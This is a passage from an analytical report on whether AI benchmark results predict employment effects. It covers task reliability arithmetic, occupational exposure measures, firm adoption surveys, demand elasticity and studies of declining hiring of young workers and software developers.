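This could explain the rise on the Remote Labor Index. If every project had ten independent parts, improving reliability on each part from 69% to 83% would be enough to raise the automation rate from 2.5% to 15.8%. The same formula makes Epoch AI's results less surprising. A model with an 82% chance of meeting each of ten independent rubric items would complete only 14% of tasks perfectly, so it could easily complete none in a small set.

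Real jobs don't follow the formula closely, though. On version 1 of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra's average score was 59.3%. If each task had ten equal and independent parts, the model would have fully passed about 0.5% of tasks. It passed 34.2%, roughly what the formula gives for two parts. This is only a rough check, because the average includes some graded measures of quality as well as parts that are simply right or wrong. But it suggests that a model gets everything right on some tasks and very little right on others.

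If a model's errors cluster in certain kinds of jobs, finished work appears earlier than it would if errors were independent. The later rise is more gradual, because AI becomes reliable at one kind of job after another. Suppose each job has ten parts, and a model gets every part right on half of all jobs and 80% of the parts right on the other half. Its average reliability is 90%, but 55% of its work is acceptable, compared with 35% if every part had the same independent 90% chance of being right.

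A single weak skill has the opposite effect. If a model is 99% reliable on nine parts and 30% reliable on the tenth, its average is 92%, but only 27% of its work is acceptable. Further gains on the nine easy parts would hardly help. This may happen in projects where a model can write the code and text but can't check whether the picture looks right. The acceptance rate could then stay low for a long time and jump when that skill improves.

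An early mistake can also cause later ones, as when Astra's mistaken token limit made a later conclusion wrong. A good critic can reduce such errors. If a job has ten parts, each 90% reliable, and the critic finds and fixes half the errors, each part becomes 95% reliable and the share of jobs done acceptably rises from 35% to 60%. The critic used on the Remote Labor Index could therefore have had a large effect, though the testers did not publish how much of the increase it caused.

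An employee can correct mistakes too, so work does not have to be perfect to save time. At 90% reliability, 74% of jobs would have no more than one faulty part. The difficulty is that someone has to check all ten parts to find it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the cost of checking on GDPval, where a professional takes 404 minutes to do the average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the professional redoes every rejected task from scratch,

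expected time = model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the model's win rate. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the work slower than doing it without AI. The method breaks even at a win rate of about 28%. GPT-5, at 39.0%, would have made professionals 1.12 times as fast.

The estimate could be too low because people often repair a faulty draft instead of starting again. It could also be too high because it leaves out the damage from catastrophic failures, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic. With the same review time, the work would be about 2.6 times as fast at a 90% win rate and 3.6 times as fast if the model never lost. Further gains would require employers to trust the model enough to check less.

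## From tasks AI can do to jobs: coverage, adoption and demand

Even if AI did a task well enough for any employer, the effect on jobs would depend on how much of an occupation that task makes up, how many firms use AI for it, and whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. Benchmarks help estimate only the first of these, and only for a minority of occupations.

### Which occupations benchmarks cover

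The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks for them. Lawyers have 22, including drafting wills and supervising legal assistants. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a language model to match the items in 29 benchmarks to these tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 5%, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task.

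Counting an occupation as covered when benchmarks test just one of its tasks sets a low bar. Mercor also weighted tasks by estimated working time and concluded that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They include many of the lawyers' tasks that suit AI, but hardly any of the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks, which suit AI about as well.

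Mercor's choice of benchmarks makes the gap look larger than it is. It left out saturated benchmarks and those made up only of questions, and it limited the number per job family so that software would not dominate. Mercor calls the results provisional. It also has a commercial interest in finding gaps, because it sells evaluations and training data to AI labs and other companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), predicts that every job will need its own agents. However, *AI Agents for Human Work*, an academic project whose method Mercor followed, also reports a gap, with agent benchmarks focused on programming while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

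O*NET's task lists are incomplete too. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the database lacks. Any estimate that averages over O*NET's tasks leaves these out.

Even good coverage of an occupation can be limited to its best-defined tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. The tasks were well defined and of medium length, so this impressive result provides little evidence about the parts of the job where an accountant must work out what a client's records mean.

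### Measuring exposure

Economists fill the gaps with estimates of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used to do. The most widely used ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that, on these ratings, over 46% of workers have jobs in which GPT-4 and the software likely to follow could speed up more than half of their tasks.

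A model can produce such ratings for every occupation in minutes. The *US Job Market Visualizer* lets anyone write a prompt and have a model score 342 occupations. Its web page says it is not "a serious economic publication", and a different prompt could give a different map.

Other researchers look at skills instead of tasks. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) reports an estimate that current AI tools overlap with skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

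Anthropic calculates "observed exposure" from records of what people do with its Claude models. The measure identifies which of the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up are already being automated at work. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* explains that it gives more weight to cases where AI does the task than to those where it assists a person.

One job can therefore have several exposure figures. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on letters, 30% on data entry and 30% at a front desk. If a model could halve the time for letters and data entry, theoretical exposure is 70%. If people have so far automated only the data entry, observed exposure is about 30%. If the model gets 80% of the entries right, a measure that allows for failures gives 24%. In January 2026, Anthropic made this last kind of adjustment, weighting tasks by success rate and importance, and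 found that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

The measures agree fairly well on which tasks suit AI. Anthropic (2026) found that 68% of Claude use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated fully feasible for a model alone, and only 3% was on tasks they had rated infeasible. The 2023 ratings were thus a good guide to which tasks people would use much later models for.

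The estimates differ in size. Anthropic calculates from the same ratings that language models could in theory help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration, but observed exposure is much lower. The observed figures come from one company's products and may be too low. In a survey for Anthropic's June 2026 report, Claude users said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implied, though users of an AI product may overrate it.

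High exposure has not always led to job losses. IBTimes UK cites a 2009 study that rated about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later the losses had not appeared in employment data. Exposure scores also don't distinguish workers AI will replace from those it will make more valuable.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the latest period, the two weeks to 1 November.

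Longer trends in this survey are easy to misread because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it broadened the question, the figure jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows adoption nearly doubling at once. In October 2026, after a presidential order, the Bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence". This change seems to have had little effect, since the next result was 24.2%.

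AI adoption varies widely with firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found adoption rates of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five.

Other sources give higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with payment records from the finance company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports results from a survey of individuals.

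| Source | What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A US firm used AI in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Survey of individuals | A member of the US labour force uses generative AI | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp | A US customer paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
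| McKinsey | A respondent reports regular use somewhere in the organisation | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Most of the spread in adoption estimates comes from differences in which businesses are sampled. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while the typical firm in the Census survey is small. Ramp's customers may also be keener on software than other businesses. But payment records miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes.

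The depth of use matters more for jobs than any of these percentages. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra Census questions from the winter of 2025–26 and found that, of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions and 66% used it only to assist with tasks. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

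Only 2% of firms in the Census data said AI had reduced their employment. Bonney and colleagues found that such cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it. After accounting for these two factors, they found no separate link between workers' own use of AI and cuts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that forecasters should track how many functions a firm has reorganised around AI. Federal surveys are not well suited to that. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises them for often using yes-or-no questions and not linking the answers to what happens to a firm's workers.

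### Saved time, bottlenecks and checking

Suppose a team of ten completes six projects a month. Two people decide what to build, six build it, and two check and deliver it. AI then lets the builders work twice as fast.

If nothing else changes, the team still completes six projects, because the people who decide and check are already fully occupied. Half of the builders' time is now spare. To benefit, the firm has to cut staff or move some builders to deciding and checking. Six projects now need seven people, so a reorganised team of ten could complete 8.6.

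Checking reduces the gain. If AI's work takes 50% longer to check than human work, six projects need three checkers and eight people in total, so the team of ten completes 7.5 projects. The labour needed per project falls by only a fifth, even though AI has doubled the speed of building.

In general, if AI takes over a share a of the work, and people still spend a fraction c of the old time on instructions, checking and repairs,

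labour per unit = 1 − a + a × c

Neither number can be calculated from a benchmark score. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a review in which the share of time programmers spent coding ranged from 9% to 61% across studies. If AI wrote all the code perfectly and nobody had to check it, programmers would produce 1.1 times as much at the low end of that range and 2.6 times as much at the high end.

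Checking AI's work can take substantial time. On GDPval, reviewing a model's attempt took professionals 27% as long as doing the task themselves, not counting time spent fixing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite SWE-chat, records from open-source programmers who agreed to log their work with coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the versions the programmers saved. These volunteers may not be typical, but the code they discarded still took time to request and judge. Hong and colleagues suggest that the need to find and fix AI's mistakes may be one reason economic effects have lagged behind benchmark scores.

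The formula also implies that automating the last remaining tasks raises output per person the most. If the AI's work needs no checking, automating half the work doubles output per person, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. An occupation can therefore look safe for years because of one bottleneck, then change quickly once AI can handle it.

### What happens to demand

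Needing less labour per unit reduces employment only if sales don't grow enough to compensate. Suppose AI halves the labour needed per unit and the price falls in proportion. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, and

labour demand after / labour demand before = ½ × 2^ε

| Price elasticity | Change in sales | Change in labour demand |
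|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | None |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

An AI system with a given set of benchmark scores could therefore shrink one occupation by more than a quarter and expand another by two fifths.

The example uses assumptions that favour workers, because prices fall in proportion only if labour is the whole cost and competition forces firms to pass on the savings. If labour is half the cost and other costs stay the same, the price falls by only 25%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54%, but labour demand falls by 23%. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.4. The cost of the AI also limits how far prices can fall.

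Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to be highly elastic. They contrast it with demand for food, which is limited by how much people can eat, so mechanisation drastically reduced the number of farm workers. Demand for software has had no such limit so far, and a modern car runs on something like 100 million lines of code. Tawil uses the supermarket checkout as a stylised example of inelastic demand. If one employee with four kiosks replaces four cashiers, shoppers do not buy four times as many groceries.

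Tawil's historical example is the hand-weavers who lost their work to mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. Fixed demand probably does not explain their loss, because people bought much more cloth as it became cheaper, but the looms made the extra cloth without hand-weavers. Higher sales protect an occupation only while each unit still requires some of that occupation's labour.

Executives seem to expect fairly weak demand. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they predicted that over three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. If firms passed on the whole productivity gain as lower prices, those predictions would imply a demand elasticity of about 0.6. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

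### How quickly firms will change

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will spread through the economy as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their original 2025 essay, as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, expected transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from its development into products and its diffusion, as people and organisations learn to use it. Benchmarks measure progress at the first stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that testing models doesn't show whether products are useful.

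Their 2026 essay applies this to programming, which they describe as a sandwich. AI has compressed the middle layer, writing the code, but people still have to decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. They don't expect better models alone to remove these outer layers. Once AI can make a decision reliably, every competitor can use it for that decision, so human effort moves to harder ones. Liability law also gives firms a reason to keep a responsible person in charge.

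People who expect rapid change object that this describes tools, which a firm has to fit into its staff's work. Tawil sets out their case, which centres on a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do a whole remote job. It could fill a vacancy with the same manager, files and instructions as a new employee, so the firm would have little to redesign. It would also cost less and work around the clock. Established firms that hesitated would face new competitors built around AI. Supporters cite results such as GPT-5.4's on GDPval, where experts rated its work at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time. One supporter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

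The Census figures from 2026 fit the slower view better. Adoption rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month, and at that rate half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029, many of them only for a few functions. Firms also predicted their own adoption well. During the winter they expected to reach 22% within six months, and adoption was 21.5% and 21.8% in the July surveys. It did not jump when much better models came out. A straight-line projection may underestimate future adoption, however, because new technologies often spread faster once they are familiar. Among Ramp's customers, the share paying for AI rose from 35% to 50.4% in the year to March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026).

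New firms adopt AI much faster than older ones did, which supports the argument about competition. JPMorganChase found that 10% of the small businesses in its 2025 cohort had paid for AI within six months, a level that an older cohort took more than six years to reach. Part of that difference arises because small businesses had little AI to buy before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Software is the hardest case for both sides. Programmers adopted coding agents quickly and face few regulatory barriers, yet Demirer and colleagues found that a huge increase in code led to only 30% more releases. That is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but weaker evidence that they will last. Narayanan and Kapoor say that deciding and delivering have resisted AI for reasons other than limits to its capability. But in Epoch AI's tests, models did worse on open-ended work that needed judgement. That is a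 capability limit, and future models may overcome it.

Firms may also choose to drop a bottleneck such as human review. Narayanan and Kapoor treat unsupervised use of agents for serious work as rare and embarrassing, but admit that nobody has good data on how common it is. In Amplifying's sample of merged code written by agents, 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub. Some of that code may have been trivial, and some reviews may have happened elsewhere, but the figure is too high to assume that people check agents' work.

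The drop-in argument remains largely untested because no system can yet do a whole job of this kind. The best one completed 15.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both sides would predict slow adoption of today's tools, so that slowness doesn't show how firms would treat a system that needed no help. The closest thing to a test is Epoch AI's partial handover of basic charting, but an AI research group is unusually willing to hand work to AI, and charting is only a small part of a job.

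Both arguments assume, perhaps wrongly, that firms adopt AI before it affects their staffing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%, so the exact share is doubtful. But if some employers act on what they expect AI to do, impressive benchmark scores could lead them to hire less before the models can do the work.

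## What employment data show, and when the changes began

US data show no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused. Software development is the best test of whether benchmark scores predict job losses, and job openings for developers fell sharply before any model could do much of their work.

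### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure ratings and divided them into five groups.

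OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with keeping pace, the exposed occupations therefore fell short by

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the gap does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

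Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. A slump in their industries would normally hurt them too, so a slump alone is less likely to explain the gap. But US firms have recently been hiring and firing few people, which hurts those looking for a first job, whatever the cause.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study by Hyman and colleagues (2026) that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

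Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude users hand over whole tasks. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on this kind of automation, and the difference was smaller for older workers. In occupations where people mostly used Claude to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

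The headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are not directly comparable. The 13% in the paper's first version and the 16% in its second (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) were adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, but the 19% was not. Without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

US Census Bureau data that link workers to employers show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used them to compare industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their adjusted employment fell by 12% over ten quarters. Few firms could have reorganised entry-level work around a chatbot quickly enough to explain the immediate drop. They may have acted on expectations, or something else may have affected the same industries at the same time.

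Data on occupations miss graduates who never enter the occupation they trained for. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, avoids this problem by comparing college majors. For new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession.

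The size of the national effect is much less certain. In ADP's data, young people's employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster.

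Some young people may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample, which includes very few firms with under ten employees. There is good evidence of a real decline in office industries, but applying the 19% figure to the whole economy would be a mistake.

### Studies of the whole workforce

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks how fast the mix of occupations is changing. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of employment in occupations exposed to it should be shrinking. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports broad stability in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) notes that the change began before AI was widely used.

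A mid-2026 update still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. Kelly (2026) reports in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that the researchers compare AI's effect so far to the early days of the internet.

In the best-known study from outside the United States, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) examined Danish records and found that generative AI use had little effect on workers' wages or employment (summarised in Crane and Soto, 2026, *AI and Coder Employment*). That fits what most executives reported in Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey. But the Danish study came out before the coding agents of 2026, and a study of how AI use affects workers may miss people whom firms never hired.

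Pay could fall even if employment does not. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations with heavy Claude use. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, and top earners saw no significant effect. This pattern is surprising given how heavily well-paid programmers use AI, so something else may be responsible.

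Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The newest estimate, and one of the largest, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to firms not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

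The shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is the difference between the actual figure of 31.9 million and the 33.4 million expected if employment had kept growing at its old rate. If growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year slower anyway, there is no shortfall. The fall of 700,000 doesn't rely on a trend, but its size depends on the starting date, which came soon after a hiring boom.

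Job postings provide better evidence of a link to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In ADP's data, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Their employment in those groups fell by 11%, so the loss is at most

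0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.6% of all employment

A study of the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small spread over three and a half years. The table shows how much the comparisons differ.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25, in more and less exposed occupations, to June 2026 | Employment 19% short of keeping pace |
| Tucker | US workers aged 22–24, in more and less exposed industries within states, over ten quarters | Employment down 12% in the most exposed |
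| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates, by college major | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
| Yale Budget Lab | All US workers, by occupation, to mid-2026 | No link between AI and employment |
| Edlich and Slok | US occupations with more and less Claude use, to 2025 | No employment effect, slower wage growth |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers, by AI use | Little effect on wages or employment |
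| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | US white-collar jobs and their 2005–2019 trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs |

The choice of exposure measure also matters. Crane and Soto identified the most exposed fifth of employment using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and again using records of Claude use. Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. Both measures put nearly all programmers in the top group, so the mismatch is a bigger problem for studies of other occupations.

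### Rival explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap in employment growth between young workers in the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations. They used estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity narrowed the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

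The gap also kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and started to fall. However, the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss the effect of higher rates on technology firms that had relied on cheap financing.

The pandemic hiring boom explains part of the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. If the fall were only a correction, it should have stopped around November 2022, when relative employment was back at that level.

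A US tax change could have hurt software development in particular. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research and development costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results after removing technology firms and computer occupations, so the tax change cannot explain the gap in other fields, though it could still explain part of the fall for developers. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the change reduced research spending and another that found no fall in companies' internal research.

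Offshoring should mainly affect jobs that people can do remotely, but the gap also appears in other jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Remote work might also reduce entry-level hiring by making it harder to train new staff. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI in data from online profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found a link between AI exposure and fewer young hires.

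Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. Employment also fell in exposed occupations with few graduates, which is evidence against education being the only cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range and do not attribute all of either figure to AI.

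### Software developers and the benchmark dates

If benchmark scores change before employment does, the pattern should be easiest to see among software developers, because their work has the best benchmarks and they use AI heavily. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied a slightly wider group of "coders", who make up about 3.7% of US workers. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and has grown by about 1% since then.

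To separate a shock to coders from a slump in their industries, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had matched growth in other jobs in the same industries:

expected growth = Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry i, and gᵢ is that industry's growth in other jobs. Suppose 40% of coders work in an industry where other jobs shrink by 5%, and 60% work in industries where they grow by 2%. Coders' employment should then fall by 0.8%. If it falls by 4%, the remaining 3.2 percentage points are specific to coders.

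Crane and Soto found that growth in coder employment slowed by a little over 3 percentage points a year beyond what their industries explain. Over three years, this implies about 500,000 fewer coding jobs. They do not conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who might have held those jobs would have found other work. The estimate is sensitive to the definition of a coder. About half of the results lost statistical significance when the group was made a quarter larger or smaller.

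Some economists see continued job growth as evidence that AI helps developers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper software has raised demand enough to increase developer employment. The growth shows that AI has not caused employment to collapse, but employment used to grow much faster, so AI may have prevented more developer jobs than it has created.

The next table sets the main employment changes beside the benchmark scores.

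| Period | Employment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pandemic hiring boom in technology | First releases of the coding tools Copilot and Codex |
| 2022 | Unemployment risk rises in exposed jobs; developer openings start to fall | Best MMLU score 67.5% in June; ChatGPT released in November |
| 2023 | Developer openings end the year less than half as high as before the fall | GPT-4 scores 86.4% on MMLU; Claude 2 solves 1.96% of SWE-bench |
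| Mid-2024 | Coder employment falls further behind other jobs in the same industries | GPT-4o solves 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August |
| End of 2024 | Developer openings roughly flat since the start of the year | o3 solves 71.7% of Verified |
| Mid-2025 | Gap for young workers in all exposed occupations at 15% | Best Verified score 74.9% |
| June 2026 | The same gap at 19% | Best Verified score 93.9% |

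The fall in openings began before SWE-bench existed, and most of it came before any model could solve a tenth of its tasks. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) found a similarly early change in unemployment records. Workers in exposed occupations had long faced a much lower risk of unemployment than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers' risk levelled off instead of rising faster.

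Nemecek, summarizing the study, adds that graduates of 2021 and 2022 entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes and took longer to find them. However, the unemployment records end in 2024, and insurance claims miss most people who have never had a job. These data are good evidence of an early decline, but they cannot rule out a later effect of AI on first-time hiring.

Other evidence points to a later change. The gap Crane and Soto measure between coders and other workers in the same industries widened significantly only in mid-2024. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) on their payroll study, reports that the decline for young exposed workers becomes significant only in 2024 after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. The two dates agree, but neither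 is precise. Crane and Soto's formal test put the break in June 2022, a date they suspect reflects both the end of the pandemic and the effect of AI, and the firm-adjusted payroll estimates are sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

If AI began to affect hiring in mid-2024, whether benchmark scores moved first depends on the benchmark and the threshold. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU 15 months earlier. The best score on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% two to six months after mid-2024 and 90% about two years after, so saturation of the coding benchmark would have come long after hiring changed, too late to serve as a warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the rise in software benchmark scores to 71.7% as background to their study, but o3 reached that score only in the last weeks of 2024.

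One argument for the indicator is that AI could reduce hiring without solving whole tasks. A senior programmer might use a chatbot for small tasks that would otherwise go to a junior, even if the same model fails most SWE-bench tasks. The slowdown in METR's first randomised trial is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. But the trial measured how long experienced programmers took on their own tasks, and could not show whether their employers needed fewer juniors.

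Employers may also have acted on what they expected AI to do. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and firing are costly, so a firm that expects to need fewer programmers soon may freeze hiring before it sees any gain in productivity. This could explain a decline in 2023 or 2024, but it does not explain one in early 2022 well, because few managers had seen a language model write code by then. Crane and Soto also think it unlikely that the first coding tools caused that year's break.

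The early decline is therefore strong evidence that AI did not cause the whole fall in developer hiring since 2022. It is much weaker evidence against an effect from 2024 onwards, because AI could have reduced hiring after an initial post-pandemic correction. The early decline also makes it hard to measure whether benchmark scores lead employment, and by how long. A forecaster who dated the decline from the fall in job openings would conclude that employment fell before SWE-bench scores rose, while one who started in 2024 might find that scores led by a short time or not at all, depending on the threshold.

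There is no sign that faster progress in AI sped up the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The gap for these workers reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.47 points a month, and grew by another four points in the next 11 months, or about 0.36 a month. Over roughly the same period, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 75% to 94%, and models improved quickly on harder coding tests. The small slowdown in the gap's growth may not be real, because the figures are rounded. Employers may also take more than a year to respond, in which case the data do not yet show the effect of the 2026 models.

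Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which comes from the same team as the payroll study, suggests a different leading indicator. It tracks groups such as young workers in exposed occupations, because changes among them may come before changes in the wider economy. Unlike benchmark scores, it measures jobs directly. But experienced workers have not shown the same changes as young workers in three and a half years, so the length of any lead is still unknown.

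## Occupations in which AI did well on tests first

Radiologists, translators and customer support agents encountered AI in their work earlier than most software developers did. Researchers reported that AI had matched professionals on published tests in radiology and translation by 2018, so there has been time to see what happened in those two occupations afterwards.

### A test for a leading indicator

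A forecaster can as easily find occupations where jobs declined after AI did well on a test as occupations where they didn't. To avoid picking whichever example suits the argument, the forecaster has to set a benchmark threshold, an outcome and a maximum lag before looking at the employment data.

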